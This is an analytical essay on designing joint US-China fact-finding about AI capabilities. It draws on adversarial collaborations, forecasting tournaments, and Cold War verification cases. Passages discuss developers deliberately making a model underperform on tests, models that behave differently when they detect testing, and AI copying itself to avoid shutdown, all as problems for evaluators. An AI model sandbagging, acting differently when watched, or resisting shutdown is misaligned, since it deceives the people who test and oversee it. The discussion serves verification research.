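Some suspicion of an opponent's proposals is reasonable. As *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out, someone unsure of a proposal's value can learn something from an opponent's support for it. A laboratory that suggests a particular test of AI models probably expects to do well on it. This reason for suspicion weakens once people can study the proposal for themselves.

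People may also care who appears to have won. In *Topology of a Gordian Knot*, Assouline and Trager (2015) surveyed a representative sample of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza about a settlement with fixed terms. Approval depended strongly on whether the survey presented the settlement as a negotiating defeat for the Israelis. A government that announced a joint finding on AI as a victory over its rival might make the finding harder for the rival's public to accept.

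### Are specialists different?

These experiments tested members of the public, most of whom had little to lose by being wrong. Kahan and colleagues thought this explained the bias. One person's mistaken belief about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with friends and neighbours about it can harm that person socially. AI scientists have more reason to be accurate, because colleagues may remember a bad estimate. They may also have more to lose by dissenting, if an employer or ministry dislikes the answer. We therefore cannot infer from these results whether specialists are more or less biased than the public.

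Research teams given the same data often reach different conclusions, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025). Teams make many small choices about methods, and reasonable choices can lead to different answers even when nobody is trying to please a government.

Specialists can also hold on to their views through long discussions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which specialists spent four months debating threats to humanity with "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Neither side changed the other's views much, although the organizers rewarded persuasive arguments. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that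 events will soon embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

The near-term forecasts were far from perfect. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups were too cautious, so the average of their forecasts would also have been years too late.

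Good evidence can change beliefs that seem motivated. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which people who believed a conspiracy theory talked to an AI that answered their particular reasons. Their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. Perhaps some people who seem stubborn have never heard a good answer to the evidence they rely on.

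### Kahneman against Hertwig

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on the tests that will decide between their views. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out influential rules for the method. They thought they had invented the method, but acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Edwin Locke had already helped two other opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, do something similar.

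Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about why people make a well-known reasoning mistake. Participants read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had campaigned against discrimination as a student. Many judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people made the mistake because Linda resembles their idea of a feminist. Hertwig thought many people read "bank tellers and active feminists" as meaning both groups added together. He predicted that the mistake would disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and Kahneman predicted that it would not.

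Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. The two opponents planned the first experiment together, and then each could propose one more. Each group of participants estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted just one of the three descriptions in the table, sometimes alongside unrelated filler descriptions, such as schoolteachers.

| Experiment | Fillers | Bank tellers | Feminist bank tellers ("and") | Feminist bank tellers ("and are") |
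|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planned jointly | One | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 2, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21 | 30 | 22 |
| 3, proposed by Kahneman | Five | 14 | 26 | 23 |

Kahneman's prediction held in experiments 1 and 3, and Hertwig's held in experiment 2, so each man did well in the experiment he had proposed. Nobody had expected the fillers to matter so much. Kahneman called the result of experiment 2 "a complete surprise", but still thought the other two experiments had conclusively rejected Hertwig's explanation. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguous wording was only one cause, and argued that a researcher could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the fillers.

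The two men still disagreed, but about something narrower and easier to test. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. Participants again made the mistake with the Linda story, but not with a second story about a man called James, and the results did not support Hertwig's explanation.

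Mellers and colleagues drew up a procedure based on what had gone well and badly. Before the first study, each side should say which results would change its mind at least a little, and how it would interpret an unexpected result. The arbiter writes these answers down so that nobody can misremember them. The arbiter also controls the data, and can publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. Everyone should agree on deadlines, because delay causes conflict, and expect the first study to be inconclusive.

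### Do the adversaries change their minds?

Isch and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. None said the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own. Five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough.

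Motivated reasoning could explain this, even though the procedure was designed to control it. But the results may really have been mixed, and scholars who lost may have been less willing to answer the survey. An arbiter of several collaborations said the results had not yet justified a complete change of mind and tended to show that both sides had exaggerated. Nearly all the scholars said they would collaborate this way again, though Isch and colleagues heard from nobody who had abandoned a collaboration.

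Recent projects show a similar pattern. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, tested 6,181 Americans to find out whether conservatives, people at both political extremes, or neither are slower to change their beliefs when they see evidence. They concluded, in the words of their subtitle, that "The Answer Depends on the Question".

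Supporters of rival theories of consciousness are running another collaboration, INTREPID. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), one of its papers, warns that looking for tests on which all the theories make predictions can lead to compromises. The tests may then concern side issues, where a wrong prediction does a theory little damage. AI researchers could make the same mistake by agreeing on an easy test, like the mathematics competition on which DeepSeek's V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored the same.

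### Eight weeks on AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, followed its 2022 tournament with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. The project brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried participants were specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

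The sceptics first read the main arguments for concern. Participants then debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarize each other's views. Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change people's forecasts. They and the organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of the four most promising.

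| Median answer | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

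Even the small changes in the second and third rows had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of those six attributed this to how policymakers and the public were reacting to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

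The participants could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species. These could be honest differences in prior belief. But the worried participants came through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for the project, and from a community where concern about AI is common. Both groups said they would treat it as strong evidence if their own peers changed their minds, which may reflect sensible trust in good judges or a wish to agree with colleagues.

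### Scientists who answer to a government

A debate about 2100 is a hard case for any method, because nobody will learn the answer for decades. Scientists who disagree about the current AI gap could run a test within weeks. If they first wrote down what each result would mean, they would find it harder to explain away an unwelcome one. Writing this down would also force a liar to make a prediction that the test might disprove.

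The scientists would need to separate out the parts of the dispute that a test can settle. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper, sorts disagreements about AI risk into definitions, facts, causes and moral judgements. Disputes about the gap between countries' AI capabilities involve all four. Epoch AI's estimates of four and six months differ largely because they use different definitions of catching up, a difference scientists could settle by talking. A joint test could show which models are better, but not whether export controls caused the gap or are morally right.

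The larger difficulty is that Kahneman and Hertwig were free to concede, at the risk of some pride. A scientist who answers to a government could lose a post for signing an embarrassing finding, or break secrecy law by explaining why an estimate had changed. Either government might also tell its scientists which findings to accept. Outsiders would then have the same doubt that readers had about the Wuhan report's verdict on laboratories.

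The arbiter's powers would be weaker too. A psychologist who walks out knows that the arbiter still has the data and can publish. A government can keep the data at home and order its scientists to leave even if they agree with the results. Volunteers are also easier to work with than delegates. Rosenberg and colleagues picked people who seemed likely to collaborate, and kept them anonymous in the report. The scholars in Isch and colleagues' paper advised choosing one's adversary carefully, which a scientist cannot do if the other government makes the choice.

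Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about what their data meant, but both could see all of it. An American and a Chinese scientist who disagree about unreleased models may each have evidence that would change the other's mind but be forbidden to share it.

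## How to design joint fact-finding on AI that resists misstatement

Kahneman and Hertwig could both look at all of their data, but scientists from rival states seldom could, and some mistakes about a rival's capabilities lasted more than a decade.

| Case | Who misled, and in which direction | Who had reason to believe it | What corrected it | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bombers | Soviet air displays, upwards | US Air Force, some senators | Tail numbers, U-2 photographs, then Sputnik | About 2½ years |
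| Soviet missiles | Khrushchev, upwards | US Air Force, missile makers, Democrats | Satellite photographs, a Soviet informant | About 4 years |
| Size of Soviet nuclear tests | US officials, upwards | Opponents of a test ban | Seismologists' data, then a jointly measured explosion | About 11 years |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax | Soviet officials and physicians, downwards | Supporters of the biological weapons treaty | Autopsy tissue, victims' addresses, wind readings | About 14 years |
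| Wuhan laboratories | Unknown (the laboratories denied an accident) | Chinese officials, the laboratories' foreign partners | Nothing so far | Unresolved after 5 years |
| Training cost of DeepSeek's V3 | Commentators, who took one run for the whole cost | Critics of export controls | DeepSeek's own paper, arithmetic | Weeks |
| Lag of DeepSeek's V4 | DeepSeek, probably slightly upwards | Customers, Americans who say China is close | Outside tests | Weeks at most |

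Most of the corrections came from evidence that the people making the claim did not control or had not thought to hide. The speed of correction depended largely on access. Corrections took weeks when outsiders already had the model, years when they had to photograph a closed country from above, and more than a decade when they needed the host's permission.

The two kinds of misstatement called for different evidence. To disprove Khrushchev's boasts, the Americans had to look everywhere a missile might be. A single collection of tissue was enough to disprove the Soviet physicians, but the Soviet government wanted to hide the truth and controlled the city where the tissue was.

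An inquiry that guarded only against dishonest hosts would have missed the errors in two of the cases. American officials overestimated Soviet tests, and commentators misread a figure that DeepSeek had explained.

The table is a biased sample because it omits undiscovered deceptions. Successful understatements are probably the hardest to discover, so mistakes may last longer on average than these cases suggest.

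### Choosing the question and fixing the method

No single test can settle how far China is behind. Stanford University's AI Index gave the best American model a lead of 2.7% in March 2026, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The index used ratings from Arena, where people compare the answers of two unnamed models. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap in test scores at 15% early in the year, 9% in May and 3% after a DeepSeek release in September, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Both articles come from Chinese state media, but the figures are American. The figures differ at least partly because they measure different things, and none of them shows how many months China would need to catch up.

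A joint inquiry needs narrower questions. It might ask whether the best model each country's developers have released by 1 March can complete at least half of 200 new programming tasks, with the same tools and time limit. The experts of 1958 specified their network this precisely, so later scientists could show exactly where the experts had gone wrong. The Wuhan team's phrase "extremely unlikely" was too vague to check in this way. Narrow questions would still leave out some of what governments want to know, and the scientists should say so in their findings.

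The inquiry should fix its methods and thresholds before anyone sees a result. Luck alone could move a model's score on 200 such tasks by about seven percentage points in either direction if its true success rate is half. The scientists could therefore agree in advance to treat any score between 43% and 57% as undecided. Otherwise the two sides could disagree about whether 52% is a pass or noise. Definitions also affect results. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from four months to six under a stricter definition of catching up. Scientists who knew which figure their government preferred would find it hard to choose a definition fairly.

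Choosing who writes the tasks is also difficult, because people distrust an adversary's proposals, sometimes with good reason. Each side could write and seal several hundred tasks, and a third party could then draw 100 at random from each set. If each model did better on its own side's tasks, the inquiry could measure and report that advantage.

The scientists should also first try the test on a dozen published models of known ability. The experts of 1958 based their conclusions about underground explosions on the Rainier explosion alone, and the next few explosions undermined their agreement.

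### Testing both sides and keeping the records

Each country should accept the same tests it asks of the other. In Wuhan, only Chinese laboratories were open to inspection, so China bore all the risk and had little to gain by being generous. In the nuclear case, each side knew that any restriction it imposed might apply to its own scientists a few weeks later.

Reciprocity is harder to arrange in AI because most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight and most of the leading American ones are not. If each country gave the other the same access to its released models, the American side would gain almost nothing new, since it can already download most of the leading Chinese ones. A fairer exchange might cover one unreleased model from each country, or let Chinese scientists test a closed American model under supervision in return for details of how a Chinese one was trained.

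Both sides should receive every question, every answer and the test settings, not just the scores. The Wuhan team's summary table hid a wrong date for the earliest known patient. A table of AI scores could similarly hide a badly configured server or a marking program that rejected correct answers.

A joint inquiry could deposit copies of its records in both countries and with an arbiter in a third, to protect the evidence in case one side later regrets sharing it. After the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, the KGB took the hospital files, but it missed the pathologists' tissue samples and could not alter the city's wind readings archived in Colorado.

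The inquiry could store a fingerprint of each model it tests, a short code that a computer calculates from the whole file. Changing even one of the model's parameters would change the code, but nobody can work out the model from the code. If a laboratory later published a model and claimed that the inquiry had tested it, anyone could calculate that model's fingerprint and compare the two. Storing and checking fingerprints would cost almost nothing.

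### Who takes part and what they publish

An inquiry should include people whose interests conflict, and a balance of nationalities does not guarantee this. The American side could include someone from a company that wants to sell chips to China and someone who wants to stop the sales. The Chinese side could include a founder looking for investors and a researcher who needs the export controls lifted. In the missile gap debate, the Army's and Navy's interests conflicted with the Air Force's, and their self-interested estimates were the most accurate.

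Opponents also need the data and enough time to answer each other. In 1958 the Soviet delegation gave up its theory about microphones after seeing the Western observations. The physicians who toured America in 1988 were asked many questions, but nobody in the audience had the results of the other autopsies. A written exchange before publication would let each side point out what the other had left out.

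The findings should include ranges and the reasons for any dissent. Dissent alone may not help much. The American missile estimate of August 1960 was full of dissents, yet the true figure fell outside its whole range because all the agencies had assumed that the Soviets wanted to deploy their first missile widely. If every dissenter has to state the assumptions behind an estimate, readers can at least see which assumptions nobody has questioned.

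Joint fact-finding should be kept as separate from policy decisions as possible. Suppose Washington promised to relax its chip controls if an inquiry found China more than a year behind. Chinese laboratories would have a reason to do badly on the test, and American supporters of the controls would have a reason to make it easier. The inquiry should report before governments decide what to do about its results, and should make no recommendations. Governments will still guess at the consequences, as they did in 1958, but a guess gives scientists a weaker incentive to misstate than a promise does.

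Finally, scientists need some protection if they contradict their own government. Each could send estimates privately to the arbiter, who would publish them without names. Both governments could also agree in writing beforehand which subjects their scientists may discuss, so that nobody has to judge during a meeting whether an answer is a crime. These protections are weak, because an official who sees one dissenting estimate from a delegation of five can probably guess whose it is, and no foreign arbiter can stop a ministry from blocking a promotion. The Sverdlovsk pathologists published only after the state that might have punished them had collapsed, so an inquiry should rely as little as possible on scientists being willing to contradict their governments.

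### If the laboratory submits a weaker model

Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a rival laboratory's best model is above some threshold of ability. A model above the threshold passes their test 80% of the time (the test's sensitivity), and a model below it passes 10% of the time (the false positive rate).

In 1,000 hypothetical cases, 500 laboratories would have a capable model, and 400 of them would pass the test. Of the 500 without one, 50 would pass by luck. A pass should therefore make the testers 89% sure that the laboratory has a capable model (400 of 450 passes). A fail should lower their confidence to 18% (100 of 550 fails).

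This assumes that the laboratory submits its best model. If half of the 500 laboratories with a capable model submit a weaker one instead, 200 of the 250 that submit their best model pass, as do 25 of the 250 that submit a weaker one. A laboratory that passes now has an 82% chance of having a capable model (225 out of 275), and one that fails has a 38% chance (275 out of 725).

The table shows what happens if the testers try to improve matters.

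| Situation | Chance of a capable model after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every laboratory submits its best model | 89% | 18% |
| Capable laboratories substitute a weaker one half the time | 82% | 38% |
| The same, but the test never makes a mistake | 100% | 33% |
| The same, with the original test and a check that catches half the substitutions | 81% | 27% |
| Capable laboratories always substitute a weaker one | 50% | 50% |

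A perfect test barely helps with understatement, because testers who are given the wrong model will correctly find that it is weak. Even an imperfect check on which model they were given helps more. Repeating the test has the same limitation, since even after three failed independent tests, the chance that the laboratory has a capable model is still 34%.

A laboratory that wants to look stronger than it is has fewer options, because it cannot submit a model it does not have. It could train its model on leaked questions, or secretly pass the questions to someone else's better model. If half of the weak laboratories did this and passed 80% of the time, a pass would mean only a 64% chance of a capable model. Testers can largely prevent this cheating by writing new questions and disconnecting the computers from the internet. They have no equally simple way to make a laboratory bring its best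 model, so tests guard better against exaggeration than against understatement. A developer can also make a capable model do badly on purpose, which would have the same effect on these figures as withholding it.

An inquiry should therefore report a pass as showing that the laboratory can do the task, but a fail as showing only that the model it brought did not do it.

### Checking compute and models without exposing secrets

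To learn whether a laboratory is holding something back, testers need evidence about its computers or its staff, and the transparency-security trade-off is most severe for this kind of evidence. Arms inspectors have sometimes found a measurement that reveals only what they need to know, and Fujimoto and Benz describe one in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz say AI has no equivalent yet because researchers do not agree on any measurement that shows conclusively what a model might do.

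Engineers have proposed several substitutes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. A state has to show that the computing it declares is what it says it is, and that there is no large undeclared computing elsewhere. They describe six ways of checking:

- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
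- sensors that measure things such as the chips' power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by each state's own intelligence agencies

A trusted execution environment could let outsiders test a secret model. It is a sealed area, available on some chips, where a program can run without even the computer's owner seeing inside. Both sides would first inspect and approve the testing program. The laboratory would then load its encrypted model, and the testers would load their encrypted questions. The chip would release only the score and a signed statement of which program and model it had run.

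The sealed area lets the testers confirm which model they tested, but not whether the laboratory has a better one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests checking that the model is identical to the one customers use or the one produced by a particular training run. That would work for a model already on sale, but the testers can't make this comparison with a model that nobody outside the laboratory has heard of.

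They would then need an account of what the laboratory's chips had been doing. In compute accounting, a data centre logs its work, and inspectors check the log by rerunning some of that work. The aim is to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a large secret project. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips like those that trained V3, and its log accounts for 95% of their time. The other 5% equals 500 chips running continuously. Pre-training V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours, so 500 chips would need a little over seven months. The inspectors could rule out a secret V3 from the past month, but not from the past year. They also could not rule out an equally good model that needed much less compute, because training methods are improving quickly.

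Governments cannot use most of these methods yet. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of those they reviewed needed years of research. They thought simple versions of the sealed test would be available soon, but that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a determined state. Baker and colleagues also expect states to be able to get around the chip-based methods until engineers have made substantial progress. In addition, either Chinese scientists would have to trust the security of an American chip design, or American scientists would have to trust a Chinese one.

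Both papers say that low-technology methods could begin sooner. Inspectors could visit data centres and count chips immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart think such access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though they do not know how well the programmes would work.

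The Sverdlovsk case is a reason to be cautious about interviews. Meselson left Moscow with a false account because the Soviet government had chosen whom he met, and local officials who knew better were in Sverdlovsk. Interviews would be far more useful if the visitors picked names at random from a staff list, questioned people separately and compared their answers.

Both papers are mainly about enforcing treaties, which is harder than checking a scientist's claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what V3 needed, and gives inspectors continuing access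 to chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might leak sensitive information and that governments do not yet have the will to sign. An inquiry into how good two countries' models are would need only a small part of these measures.

### What secrecy and export law allow

Even a modest inquiry would run into American export rules and Chinese secrecy law. Whistleblowers would be in the most danger, because the undeclared data centres that investigators most want to hear about are also the most likely to be state secrets. Even a technically ready programme would therefore not be ready for use between the two countries until both had made such disclosures legal.

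Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, worried that joint research might help a rival catch up, reveal military secrets or let one side hide a flaw in shared software. Tests of whether a model can help make biological or nuclear weapons are especially awkward, because a good question may contain information that nobody wants to publish. Bucknall and colleagues thought verification methods and shared protocols were probably the best subjects for cooperation. If they are right, rivals can more easily work together on how to test a model than on the tests that worry them most.

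Published models avoid much of the difficulty, because American export rules generally do not cover information that is already public. But politics can still interfere. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Global Times. CAISI, which tested DeepSeek's V4 on its own servers that spring, belongs to a civilian department. If the order has no exception for testing, it could stop American officials from checking the Chinese models that are easiest to examine.

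Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about AI incidents, including discussion of what is already public. He and other American experts spoke at a Brookings event in October, reported by China Daily. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because the data it required did not exist. Joint tests of published models could supply some of that data without waiting for a treaty.

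A sensible order would be to test published models together first, and then one unreleased model from each country in a sealed environment. Visits to data centres could follow if both steps went well. The scientists would learn something about the method at each step before risking more serious secrets.

### Where an inquiry could be based

Four kinds of body could host this work, and none of them has everything it needs.

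| Host | Who takes part | What it does now | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts, advised by nominees of 29 countries including China | Reviews existing research | No American nominee, and its staff work in a British government institute |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, at most two of any nationality | Reviews existing research | American opposition |
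| Unofficial scientists' dialogues | Invited scientists | Private talks and joint statements | No power to obtain data |
| National AI institutes | Government staff | Test models | They answer to interested governments |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has the best record of bringing Chinese and Western experts into one document without giving governments control of it. Advisers nominated by countries gave only technical feedback, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) say that the independent experts had full discretion over the content. But the British government commissioned the report, and its secretariat is in the UK's AI Security Institute, according to IISD, a research institute that follows international negotiations. The United States is not on IISD's list of the countries that nominated advisers. The report also summarizes other people's evidence, so any bias in the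 published tests would carry over into it.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has better rules on paper. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts of interest. The panel is barred from prescribing policy, which fits the rule about keeping findings separate. It is also barred from dealing with military AI, and China and the United States can have at most four of its 40 members between them, too few to argue out a dispute between the two countries. The other 36 might make good arbiters.

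The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (UN 2026). The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that an American official also complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members and the influence of authoritarian regimes.

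The panel's first report, in July, did not remove doubts about its independence. Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, told reporters that it had included findings only where there was broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That rule is cautious, but it would force the panel to leave out the size of the gap between American and Chinese models, because experts disagree about it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the panel had played down its disagreements. They also noted that it relied heavily on developers' assessments of their own models despite warning against doing so.

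The panel's funding is another problem. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for its work, but the report did not say how much each gave. Four members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In September the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after a British news site reported the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed 2026). None of this shows that the findings were wrong, but a government that disliked them would have an easy excuse to reject them.

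The panel is also slow. Its next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. By then, developers will probably have replaced any models measured this autumn.

Unofficial dialogues are quicker and more private. One series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has already produced joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists. In 1986 an American environmental group installed seismometers in Kazakhstan within six weeks of signing its agreement. A similar group could start testing published models next month, but it would need official help to obtain unreleased ones. Velikhov had Gorbachev's support in 1986, and Chan told the Brookings audience that it matters to have a "green light from the top in China".

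National institutes are the only candidates that already have the staff, computers and security clearances to test advanced models. The panel's report found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable ones, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, which shows that two governments can share the work, although allies have much less to hide from each other. Chinese scientists would be suspicious of CAISI as a host because it is part of the department that runs the export controls, and Americans would be at least as suspicious of a Chinese state institute.

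The most promising arrangement divides the work. A scientists' dialogue could draft the questions, and the national institutes could run the tests, each with the other's staff present. An institute in a third country that both sides could accept, perhaps Singapore, could hold the duplicate records and arbitrate. The UN panel or the International AI Safety Report could then explain the results to other countries. The official US-China dialogue, which plans to exchange methods of testing models before release, could give the scientists the permission they need.

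### If governments send only loyal experts

Governments might send people who will say what they are told. The Soviet Union did so in 1986, and Chinese officials alone decided which Chinese scientists joined the Wuhan study. Ukraine raised the same concern about the UN panel when it abstained from the vote, saying that the Russian nominee's close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, suggested a conflict of interest. Requiring members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests will not make a loyal official independent.

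But investigators can learn a good deal from loyal experts if they ask them for the right things. The Soviet delegates of 1958 were loyal, yet they accepted Western data on microphones because they could not explain it away in front of colleagues who understood it. The Americans at Semipalatinsk in 1988 did not need to trust their hosts because they had their own measuring cable beside the bomb. A loyal expert who must predict a test score has to give either a true figure or one that the test may soon refute.

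Experts loyal to their own countries can also be useful as critics of the other side. An American who wants China to look dangerous has good reason to search for flaws in a Chinese demonstration, as a Chinese scientist does with American tests. This works only when both have the data. In the Wuhan case, the people with the strongest motive to find fault were in Washington, but the records were in China.

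The objection is much stronger when an inquiry depends on testimony. No test will reveal an unreleased model that a loyal delegation has decided not to mention, and a loyal laboratory director will not volunteer the name of an engineer who might talk. Governments can also order their delegates to block a report or go home. If one does, the arbiter should have the right to publish the completed tests and a record of which requests each side refused and when. A refusal is weak evidence, because both countries have legitimate secrets, but the record would at least show readers which capabilities the inquiry was not allowed to check.
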